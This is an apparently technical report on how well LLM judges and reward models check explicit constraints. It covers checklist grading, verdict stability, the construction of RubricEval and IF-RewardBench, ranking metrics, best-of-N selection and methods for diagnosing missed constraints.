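The builder of a yes-or-no checklist has to decide in advance whether partial compliance passes or fails. For a demand like "a date for every event", it should fail. But telling the judge to be strict doesn't reliably enforce that rule. In a test on a fifth of RuVerBench's coding items, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete satisfaction raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

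*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for checklist grading, has a default prompt with the opposite instruction, to be flexible about wording. That is sensible when the checklist item is a fact the answer should mention, but it could lead a judge to accept a paraphrase when the user asked for an exact closing sentence.

### Verdicts that change

To test how stable the verdicts were, Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same material at a temperature of 1 (a setting that lets a model's output vary) and counted the constraints whose five verdicts were not all the same. They also tested changes to the prompt's layout, such as reordering the constraints, reformatting the list or moving the sections around, with the temperature set to 0 to keep out random variation. The table shows some of their results, with the always-yes program added for comparison.

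| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 (three labels) | Not the same in all five runs | Changed by new prompt layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 77.5% | 0.592 | 9.5% | 9.0% |
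| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Always-yes program | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |

The column for repeated runs counts a constraint as inconsistent if even one of five verdicts differs, so its figures are higher than the disagreement a user would see between two runs. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave different verdicts on 7.4% of constraints between any two runs, half the figure in the table.

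Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 almost five times as likely to change a verdict when the test was repeated. The program that always answers yes never changes a verdict, so consistency can't be used to measure accuracy here either.

Rewording the answer also changed between 3.6% and 7.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, even though people had checked that each rewording left the labels unchanged. In the example with the banned letter, one version begins "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond", which puts an "e" into a sentence that had none. The label was already "no", so a stable judge should return the same three verdicts. New prompt layouts and reworded answers turned wrong verdicts into right ones about as often as the reverse, so they mostly add noise rather than push the scores in one direction.

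Voting over several runs reduces this noise. On RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues got most of the available improvement with three to five votes. Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

Newer judges can still give a different verdict when a judgment is repeated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) repeated 82 verdicts by GPT-5.6 Luna in September 2026, and 71 came out the same. For most of the criteria, the judge had to choose a level on a quality scale, which leaves more room for change than a yes or no.

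### RubricEval's easy and hard sets

A larger test, RubricEval, has 3,486 items, each a single yes-or-no question about one answer. To build it, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 20,685 checklist items from existing benchmarks and generated answers with nine open models. That was too much to label by hand, so they used language models to pick out the difficult items and label them:

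1. Four judges (an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) checked each answer against its whole checklist in one call. The researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges checked the remaining items one at a time and gave reasons. If all four now agreed, the item went into the easy set, with their shared verdict as its label. This set has 2,034 items.
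3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons on the items still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. If the two agreed, the item went into the hard set, which has 1,452 items. The researchers discarded the others.

Even the easy set thus contains only items that had caused a disagreement, and neither set measures how often a judge errs on ordinary checklists. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, where guessing gives 50%. o3 had the highest score on the hard set, 84.8%.

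The models that helped to build the hard set were also among those that Pan and colleagues tested on it. This affects the ranking:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Part in selecting or labeling the hard items |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% | Set the labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | Set the labels |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | Helped select the items |
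| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.2% | An experimental version helped select the items |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | Helped select the items |

An item reached the hard set only if the four selecting judges disagreed about it, so at least one of them had to be wrong, and their average accuracy on those verdicts could not have exceeded 75%. As with ChatGPT's role in filtering LLMBar, this means the low scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 understate how well they judge. The selection favored o3, because its verdict, formed after reading the other judges' reasons, had to match the label. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and still scored only 73.6%, so the advantage may not be large. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o are easier to interpret because neither model helped select the items. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the 27-point gap between the two suggests that judges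 have improved a lot at this task.

### How good are the labels?

Two people labeled a random sample of 160 RubricEval items without using the models' labels, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 85.0% of the time. Pan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the labels are reliable. But a judge that always agreed with those two people would score only about 85%. Gemini 3 Pro and o3 already score close to that, so the test may reveal little about how judges of their quality differ.

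Agreement might be lower still on the hard set, since the 160 items came from both. An earlier trial by the same researchers gives some idea of the difference. When the four judges agreed, their verdict matched human labels 96.6% of the time. On disputed items, the procedure with o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched them 85.4% of the time. These two figures would suggest an overall rate above 90% in the later sample, not 85%. The trial may have been too easy, because half of its answers were edits that GPT-4.1 had made to satisfy or violate the constraint. (The margin on 160 items is also 5 or 6 points either way, so chance could account for some of the shortfall.)

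More generally, several models can make the same mistake, and a label based on their agreement will then be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on seven collections of answers that people had rated on quality scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. The judges were grading quality rather than explicit constraints, and unstated conventions among the human raters may explain part of the gap.

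The models in RuVerBench made less similar errors. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding. RuVerBench's labels come from people. Two groups labeled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, and reviewers settled the differences. Human labels evidently contain some error too, but it doesn't depend on the models under test.

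### Are some constraints harder to check?

Pan and colleagues say that judges are consistently weak on format and that GPT-4o has particular trouble with ordering. The second claim is well supported, since GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of the items about order, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest, compared with 71.2% of items overall. Not all judges have this problem. On ordering, o3-mini scored 89.3% and gpt-oss-120b scored 94.7%.

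There is less evidence that judges struggle with format. All four judges in the breakdown did worse on format than on their average across counts, format and order, but only by 0.2 to 2.4 points. o3-mini did better on format (84.9%) than overall (81.4%). On RuVerBench's research reports, judges generally found format easier than logic or facts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95.6% on it. In RubricEval, judges had more trouble checking whether an answer stayed in the character the instruction assigned, and three of the four scored 4 to 6 points below their overall accuracy. Staying in character is a soft constraint, and people might also disagree about whether an answer meets it.

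### One call per constraint, or one for the whole list

A judge can check a whole list of constraints in one call or check each one in a separate call. In RubricEval, GPT-4.1 with reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with the whole list. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, scored 77.4% and 69.9%. Reasoning helped by 7 to 9 points in both formats. Pan and colleagues suggest that checking many constraints at once makes a judge more likely to miss one.

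The 12-point gap for GPT-4.1 is almost certainly too big, because every item was included after whole-list calls had produced a disagreement, so mistakes made in whole-list calls are overrepresented. The labels on the easy set are the verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other judges gave in separate calls. GPT-4.1's score of 95.7% on that set, also using separate calls, mostly shows that it repeats its earlier verdicts.

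The hard set is a fairer comparison because the four judges disagreed on its items in both formats. Separate calls still did better there, by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. But for constraints in a system prompt (standing directions from a developer), giving the judge the whole list at once did better on the hard set, at 67.4% against 63.2% for GPT-4.1 and 64.4% against 58.3% for Qwen. The paper's main text incorrectly states that separate calls did better for every type of instruction.

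RuVerBench's items came from a selection process that didn't depend on whether a judge checks items separately or together. The results suggest that the effect of combining items depends on the length of the material. On research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), putting several items in a call sometimes raised accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it slightly. On coding records averaging about 49,000 tokens, every model that Peng and colleagues tried lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than 10 points. Checking the whole list in one call may therefore be good enough for a chat answer of a few paragraphs, and it would be worth testing this on a sample before paying for separate calls.

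Separate calls cost less than you would expect from the number of calls. Judging by the cost ratios that Rao and Callison-Burch report, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-list calls for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The study's main conclusions were the same with either format, though the study was about answer quality rather than explicit constraints.

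The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of format. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same answers by Qwen2.5-7B to questions in CFBench, an instruction-following benchmark. When the judges checked all the constraints in one call without reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. Checking each constraint in a separate call with reasoning narrowed the range to between 62% and 74%. Two laboratories could publish scores 25 points apart for identical answers, so comparing models means little unless the same judge scored both. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was most accurate, though the narrower range is encouraging.

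### A test where violations were easier to find

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep following constraints over 50-turn conversations. It relies on a judge to check the constraints, so the researchers first tested four candidate judges. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 to write one answer that satisfied each constraint and one that violated it. The judges were right on 84.9% to 91.1% of the satisfying answers and 98.1% to 98.8% of the violating ones. This looks like the opposite of the result in MCJudgeBench, where judges generally recognized satisfied constraints more reliably than violated ones.

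Most of the difference probably comes from the answers. Deliberate violations, like the errors inserted in RewardBench 2, tend to be easier to spot than accidental ones, like those in MCJudgeBench, which came from a small model that was trying to comply. If a prompt asks for exactly 100 words, for example, a deliberate violation might run to 300 words and an accidental one to 97.

The labels may also explain why compliance seemed harder to confirm. Canaverde and colleagues labeled each answer by what the writing model had been told to do, and inspected only a subset by hand. If a model tried to write exactly 100 words and produced 97, its answer would still be labeled "satisfying", and a judge that correctly rejected it would be marked wrong. Such mistakes are much less likely among the violating answers, because a model trying to break a constraint rarely satisfies it by accident.

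The papers also chose their constraints differently. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if three judges agreed on whether answers followed it in at least 70% of the tasks they tried, and all three were among the four judges they later tested. RubricEval did nearly the reverse, keeping the items on which judges disagreed. The scores of 98% in the first and 56% in the second reflect these choices as well as the judges' ability. SEQUOR tested judges on one constraint at a time, while MCJudgeBench gave them the whole list.

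A judge with SEQUOR's results could still give many false alarms in ordinary use. Canaverde and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, which caught 98.8% of the violations but wrongly rejected 11.5% of the satisfying answers. At those rates, on MCJudgeBench's 555 satisfied and 98 unsatisfied constraints, it would catch about 97 of the 98 violations but also reject about 64 satisfied constraints, so roughly 40% of its rejections would be wrong. Its F1 score would be 0.94 on satisfied constraints and only 0.75 on unsatisfied ones, even though it recognizes violations more reliably than satisfied constraints. A low F1 score on a rare label is therefore not enough to show that a judge overlooks violations.

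A tester should report accuracy separately for satisfied and violated constraints, along with the number of each. IF-RewardBench, for example, has a separate score for detecting violations. With the accuracies and counts, readers can work out how many false alarms to expect at the rate of violations in their own data. If a team discards every answer its judge rejects, it loses a good answer with each false alarm. When violations are rare, even a judge that catches almost all of them may throw away more good answers than bad ones.

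## Testing whether a judge ranks several answers correctly

Best-of-N and much of reinforcement learning depend on how a judge scores several answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N uses only the top-scoring answer, but some common training methods have the model write a group of answers, then make each one more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the rest of the group. For these methods, the judge should score an answer that breaks two constraints below one that breaks only one of them, even if neither is the best.

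Accuracy on pairs only partly measures how well a judge ranks several answers. Suppose one judge ranks four answers correctly except that it swaps the best two, and another swaps only the worst two. Both order five of the six pairs correctly, but only the first would select the wrong answer in best-of-4.

Agreement across a whole dataset can mislead even more, as Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Over all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better answers than others, which is no help in choosing between answers to one prompt. Landesberg measured the practical effect as

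$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's pick} - \text{quality of random pick}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random pick}}$$

GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. On a separate set of pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. That test used two answers at a time, and Landesberg warns that the gain did not always carry over to choosing among four. The reference scores also measured general quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about explicit constraints.

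### How IF-RewardBench ranks answers

Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench to test how well judges rank answers by their compliance with explicit constraints. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 are conversations in which earlier constraints may still apply, and 247 include a system prompt. The instructions came from 14 existing benchmarks, real use of a chat service, and simple requests to which DeepSeek-R1 added constraints.

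For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight answers. If an instruction had no checklist, a language model drafted one and people corrected it. Two annotators, from a group of 22 students and graduates, then separately judged whether each answer satisfied each constraint, and an inspector helped settle disagreements. Where an instruction came with a checking program, the researchers used that instead. The final set has 6,011 answers, which satisfy 74.6% of their constraints.

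Answer v ranks above answer u only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one:

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k, \qquad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

Here j is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint k and 0 if it doesn't. The March 2026 preprint by Wen and colleagues has a misprint in the first condition, which compares v with itself, so it is always true. As printed, the formula would let two answers each rank above the other. The version published in July has the correct formula.

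Suppose someone wants an opening for a book-club discussion that asks exactly one question, stays under 20 words and names a character. Three answers do the following:

| Answer | One question | Under 20 words | Names a character | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

A ranks above B because it matches B on two constraints and does better on length. C can't be ranked against either, because it breaks the one-question constraint that both satisfy. C would rank above B by the share of constraints satisfied, but a user who cared mainly about getting a single question might prefer B. The rule makes it unnecessary to decide which constraint matters more.

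A judge with a checklist, however, ranks answers by the share of items it marks as satisfied. If it fails to detect that B is too long, it scores B 2/3, the same as A. This turns a clear preference for A into a tie, so a best-of-N system would have to choose between them at random.

### Kendall correlation

Now add a fourth answer, Z, that breaks all three constraints. The reference ranks A above B, and it ranks A, B and C above Z, which makes four ranked pairs. Kendall correlation, in the version called tau-b that allows for ties, is

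$$\tau_b = \frac{S - O}{\sqrt{R \times J}}$$

S is the number of pairs the judge puts in the same order as the reference, and O is the number it puts in the opposite order. R is the number of pairs the reference ranks, and J is the number the judge ranks instead of tying. A judge that orders all four ranked pairs correctly scores 4/4, or 1. The judge that missed B's length violation ties one pair and gets three right, so it scores 3/√12, or 0.87. A judge that put B above A would score (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. Guessing scores about 0 on average, and reversing every pair scores −1.

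A tie is therefore penalized less than a wrong order, and also less than a coin flip between A and B, which would average 0.75. This slightly favors checklists, whose scores often tie, over direct comparisons, which usually produce a winner.

Wen and colleagues don't say how they treat pairs that the reference leaves unranked, such as B and C. If these count as reference ties, a judge that got every checklist verdict right would score 0.89 in this example, because it would rank C above B. A score below 1 on the benchmark may therefore not be entirely due to the judge's mistakes.

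### Results with and without a checklist

In the checklist test, the judge checked all the constraints in one call. For overall judgments, general models compared every pair of answers, and the researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Reward models scored each answer directly. The table gives results for some of the judges, all of which newer models have since replaced.

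| Judge | Kendall, checklist | F1 on violated constraints | Kendall, overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | 0.744 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.681 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.660 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.610 | not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.628 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.531 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.496 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.285 | 0.336 | 0.129 |
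| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | not applicable | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.124 |

Even the best judge fell well short of the human score of 0.755. All eight dedicated reward models scored below 0.2. Their scores are for overall judgment, which has no human score, so comparing them with 0.755 would exaggerate how far the models trail people.

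Most judges had an F1 of at least 0.84 on satisfied constraints, but a program that always answered "yes" would score about 0.85. The scores on violated constraints are much more informative. For weaker judges, the low scores there seem to come mostly from missed violations, not false alarms. Qwen3-32B's two F1 scores are roughly what a judge would get if it caught a quarter of the violations and wrongly rejected 6% of the satisfied constraints. (This is only an estimate, because it treats averaged scores as if they came from one pool of labels.)

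Every general model ranked answers better with a checklist than without one. Without the checklist, GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.270 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.572 to 0.513. Wen and colleagues think the likely cause is that constraints are hard to pick out of a complex instruction. The way ties were treated may also account for some of the gap. People had corrected the checklists, so they were better than many that a judge would have in practice.

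Judges did best on numbers and format. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and on situation (which includes playing an assigned character). RubricEval's judges had similar trouble with assigned characters. Conditional instructions were harder than plain lists of demands. One example is a request to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The judge must work out which condition applies before it can check the answer. Accuracy also fell as the number of constraints rose and when stronger models wrote the answers, perhaps because those answers were more alike.

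The researchers tested two models with and without reasoning, and both did better with it. Turning reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.284 with a checklist, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 without one. Qwen3-32B's score with a checklist fell from 0.285 to 0.253.

Repeated sampling improved scores less reliably. With a majority vote over five runs, GLM-4.6 scored 0.484 on the checklist test, not far below a single run of GPT-5-mini. Voting barely helped Qwen3-32B on that test, where its best score was 0.298, but it raised the model's score on overall judgments from 0.129 to 0.165. Nine votes were no better than five or seven for either model.

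### When the developer and the user disagree

Without a checklist, most judges scored lowest on instructions with a system prompt. A small group of these instructions seems to account for nearly all of this result.

Fifty of the 247 come from the IHEval benchmark, and in many of these the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. In one, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks for an answer of at least two sentences, with single quotation marks, on why Algiers is the best place for a vacation. The reference gives the system prompt priority, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both preferred the answer that followed the user.

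On these 50 instructions, GLM-4.6 had a Kendall correlation of −0.568, so it usually put the answers in the wrong order. If the published score for all 247 is a simple average, removing the 50 would raise GLM-4.6 from 0.189 to about 0.38, slightly above its 0.359 on single requests. This suggests that system prompts themselves don't make ranking harder for it. Long conversations may, since it scored 0.263 on those.

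The judging prompt probably contributed to the problem, because it asked for the answer that "follows the user's instructions better" and didn't say that the system prompt had priority. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Skywork reward model had no judging prompt and still scored −0.489. A tester who wants a judge to give the system prompt priority should say so in the judging prompt. The checklist test avoided the conflict, since in the published examples the checklist contains only the constraints from the system prompt.

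### Why the leader on RewardBench 2 does badly here

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the 2025 results for RewardBench 2, both overall and on explicit constraints, so its correlation of 0.133 on IF-RewardBench is surprisingly low.

The difference in measures doesn't explain the gap between the two results. If the judge never ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.133 means that it orders about 57% of the ranked pairs correctly. On RewardBench 2, it scored the compliant answer above all three violating ones in about 66% of items, so it ordered at least that share of the pairs correctly. Conflicts between system prompts and users don't explain the gap either, because the judge scored only 0.153 on single requests.

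Its training data may be part of the reason. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the model only on 26 million preference pairs, with no labels for separate constraints. That could leave it poor at weighing several constraints, but it doesn't explain why the model did so well on RewardBench 2. A model trained on the same data but starting from Qwen3-8B did much worse, scoring 49.1% on the constraint items.

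A more likely explanation is that the tasks differ. A RewardBench 2 item tests a single constraint that a program can check. In IF-RewardBench, two answers may both satisfy three constraints, both break a fourth and differ only on a fifth, which might concern tone. A single score for the whole answer has to reflect that one difference.

The harder task doesn't affect all judges equally. When Wen and colleagues ran both tests, GLM-4.6 was 13 points behind Skywork on the constraint items from RewardBench 2 but had about twice its correlation on IF-RewardBench. The 70-billion-parameter reward model in the table, which Malik and colleagues trained, was 26 points behind Skywork on the first test and almost level with it on the second. Skywork's lead thus seems to be specific to the kind of item in RewardBench 2. (It was also no longer ahead there, at 64.4% in this run against 79.4% for Gemini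 3 Flash.)

Reward training helped Skywork, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it started from, had a correlation of 0.000 when prompted to compare answers. Liu and colleagues themselves advise against relying on a single benchmark, after finding that gains on the original RewardBench often did not appear on others.

### Do better rankings lead to better choices?

A benchmark score is useful for best-of-N if it predicts which judges will pick good answers. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per prompt on seven benchmarks, including math, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, the benchmark most relevant to explicit constraints.

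Wen and colleagues ran a similar check for instruction following. They took 300 new instructions from a chat platform, had one of the 16 models write eight answers to each, and labeled every constraint as before. Each of 15 judges then chose one answer per instruction, and its score was the average share of constraints that its chosen answers satisfied.

With overall judgments, GPT-5-mini scored highest at 0.857, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.854. Skywork scored 0.817. There is no published score for random choice, but it would probably be about 0.80, because five judges with correlations close to zero on IF-RewardBench scored between 0.796 and 0.815. The best judge therefore scored roughly five points above random choice.

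IF-RewardBench predicted the order of the judges' best-of-8 results better than older tests did. Calculated from the published scores, the Kendall correlation between overall judgments on the benchmark and best-of-8 results is 0.83, compared with 0.61 for the constraint items in RewardBench 2 and 0.63 for LLMBar's adversarial set. IF-RewardBench had an advantage because the best-of-8 check used the same answer-writing models and labeling procedure. The sample of fifteen judges is also small.

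A checklist did not always lead to better choices in the best-of-8 test. All 12 general models in this comparison had a higher Kendall correlation with a checklist, but eight of them chose better answers without one. GLM-4.6 scored 0.817 on best-of-8 with the checklist and 0.837 without it.

Ties may be the reason, because with about five yes-or-no items, several of the eight answers can easily get full marks. The researchers then used the average quality of the tied answers as the result, whereas a direct comparison can still separate them. The differences are at most two points in either direction, so some could be chance. A combined method would be worth testing, where the judge scores answers with the checklist and then compares only the ones that tie for the top score.

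### Pairs and distinctions that the benchmark leaves out

Human reviewers kept only 71.2% of the preferences produced by the ranking rule. They removed a pair if, for example, both answers broke the same constraint but one broke it less badly. They also removed pairs in which the lower-ranked answer was better in other respects, or very different in style.

This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it removes pairs like the one in the sorting example. IF-RewardBench mostly tests whether a judge can tell which answer satisfies more constraints when the answers are otherwise similar. A judge could do well on it and still prefer a polished answer that violates a constraint.

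The rule also leaves out every pair in which each answer satisfies a constraint that the other breaks. An average instruction has about seven answers, which form around 22 pairs, and the benchmark ranks only 11 of them. A best-of-N system can't skip the other pairs, because it must choose an answer even when none satisfies every constraint.

Annotators initially agreed on 92% of the constraint labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (like Fleiss' kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement). Kappa was 0.87 in the later review, but those reviewers could see the earlier labels and the reasons for them, so 0.67 is a better guide to how much people agree when they label independently.

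Yes-or-no labels are a particular problem for style constraints. If a user asks for a warm letter of condolence, one answer may be adequately warm and another much warmer. Both get a "yes", so a judge gets no credit for telling them apart. Wen and colleagues suggest finer scales for constraints like these. A scale would capture the difference between the two letters, but would also bring back the disagreements over degree that a yes-or-no checklist is meant to reduce.

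## Finding out why a constraint was missed

A judge or reward model may fail to enforce a constraint because it overlooked the constraint, checked it wrongly, or gave other qualities more weight. To narrow down the cause, a tester can change the instruction while keeping the answers fixed, then ask the judge direct questions.

### Changing the instruction

The quantity to watch is the gap between the scores of the two answers:

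$$g(x) = r(x, y_{\text{compliant}}) - r(x, y_{\text{violating}})$$

The tester has the reward model score two answers, one that follows the original constraint and one that breaks it, under four versions of the instruction: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, a version without the constraint, and a version with the opposite requirement. If removing or reversing the constraint changes the gap between the two scores no more than rewording does, the reward model has probably overlooked the constraint. An LLM judge that only names a winner gives no scores, so the tester can run it repeatedly, showing each answer first in half the runs, and use the share of runs in which it picks the answer that follows the original constraint.

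The gap between two answers' scores on the same prompt is a better measure of a constraint's effect than a single answer's score, which can change for unrelated reasons when the constraint is added or removed. Bradley-Terry training depends only on these gaps, so it doesn't fix the general level of the scores from one prompt to the next, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*. A shift in that level affects both answers equally, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

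*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows both effects in one test. A Skywork reward model scored the same answers under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a person's race. Answers written for the "white" version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, but by only 0.153. The average shift of about 0.24 can't change which answer scores higher because it applies to both kinds of answer, but the 0.18 difference between their shifts can.

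Small movements in the gap may be noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models can be good at separating good answers from bad ones and still give different scores to equally good answers. Rewording the prompt also adds some noise. In the seven reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked, it accounted for 1 to 5% of the variance in scores, a typical movement of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Testing several rewordings gives a better idea of the noise than testing one.

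The two main tests are deleting the constraint and changing it, and deleting it is the weaker test. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the whole question from the input to reward models that grade math solutions, and the scores barely changed. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with one of these models gave an average accuracy of 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. They conclude that the models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent. But when they instead replaced the question's numbers with random ones, the scores changed a lot, so the models must have been using the question when it was there. A written solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so it conflicts with a question whose numbers have changed but not with a missing one.

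The sorting example has a similar problem. Sorting 4, 2, 4, 1 normally means keeping both 4s, so a reward model could prefer the right list whether or not the user mentions duplicates. An instruction to remove duplicates is a much better test.

Deleting a constraint from the prompt is more useful when the constraint forbids something that would otherwise be fine. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), a reward model graded answers to prompts that included a "math book", with and without an instruction not to use it. Without the instruction, correct answers scored high whether or not they admitted using the book. With the instruction, admitting it changed the score, so the instruction evidently affected the grading.

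### The sorting example with invented scores

The table continues the sorting example from the start of the report. All the scores are invented.

| Instruction | Plain "1, 2, 4, 4" | "1, 2, 4" with heading and explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and keep duplicates | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Sort and keep any repeated numbers | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Sort | 1.6 | 3.0 | −1.4 |
| Sort and remove duplicates | 0.6 | 2.9 | −2.3 |

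Deleting the constraint raises the compliant answer's score from 1.2 to 1.6, but it raises the violating answer's score by even more. Including the constraint therefore shifts the gap between the two scores in the compliant answer's favor, even though that answer's scores alone would suggest that the reward model penalizes it for keeping duplicates. Reversing the requirement moves the gap by 1.5, compared with 0.1 for rewording it, so the constraint does affect the model's scores, but the wrong answer still scores higher.

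The next step is to test the effect of presentation. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to do this for reward models by rewriting the preferred answer with the same content but without its formatting, verbosity and tone, then recording how far the gap moves and whether the preference flips. Suppose the violating answer, reduced to "1, 2, 4", scores 0.4 under the original instruction. The gap is now +0.8, so the compliant answer wins. The heading and explanation had added 1.6 points, more than the violation took away, so presentation explains why the model preferred the violating answer.

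If the gap had instead stayed between −0.7 and −0.9 under all four instructions, the model would probably have overlooked the constraint. If "keep duplicates" and "remove duplicates" both moved the gap in the same direction from its value with no mention of duplicates, that would suggest the model responds to the word "duplicates" but misreads what the user wants done with them.

If the score gap between two responses stays about the same when the requirement changes, the reward model may not be taking account of the constraint, or it may be failing to detect the violation. To tell which, the tester can make the violation more obvious, for example by using a list of twenty numbers with one 4 instead of ten. If reversing the requirement now changes the gap, the model does take account of the constraint and probably failed to detect the single missing number in the earlier test. This isn't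 conclusive, because a larger violation may also have a larger effect on the score.

### Asking the judge

With an LLM judge, the tester can also show it one answer and ask only about the constraint, such as "Does this list keep every duplicate from 4, 2, 4, 1?" The tester then asks for evidence that a person or a short program can check, such as the number of 4s in the answer or, for the single-question example, a quotation of each question.

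| Result | Most likely error |
|---|---|
| The judge reports two 4s in "1, 2, 4", or quotes words that aren't there | It checked the constraint wrongly |
| It counts correctly, but its choice between two plain answers stays the same when the requirement is reversed | It overlooked the constraint when comparing |
| It counts correctly and chooses correctly between plain answers, but prefers the violating answer once that answer has a heading and an explanation | It let presentation outweigh the violation |

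Plain answers matter in the second test because a judge nearly always names a winner. If it strongly prefers the heading, it may pick the same answer under both requirements even though it registered that the requirement had changed.

The questions can also correct the error they are meant to diagnose. A judge that has just counted the 4s may then give the right verdict, so the tester should ask the questions in a new conversation and rerun the original comparison separately. A correct count shows that the judge can check the constraint, but doesn't prove that it did so the first time. The judge's explanation of its choice is even weaker evidence, because it may have made up the reason afterwards.

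### Reward models that respond weakly to the instruction

The procedure identifies the kind of error but not its cause. One suspected cause in reward models is that they rely too much on the answer and too little on the instruction.

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this, the Contrast Instructions benchmark. Each item has two similar instructions with different correct answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. The reward model has to score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" when the question is about RAM. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B were right 53.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority vote of three people, the researchers themselves, was right on 82.8% of a sample of 100.

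Shen and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and tested whether it scored higher under its own instruction than under the other one. The models were right 49.4% of the time and people 81.7%. The models' result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because it compares scores across prompts, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't set the general level of scores for each prompt. This caveat doesn't apply to the 53.6% result.

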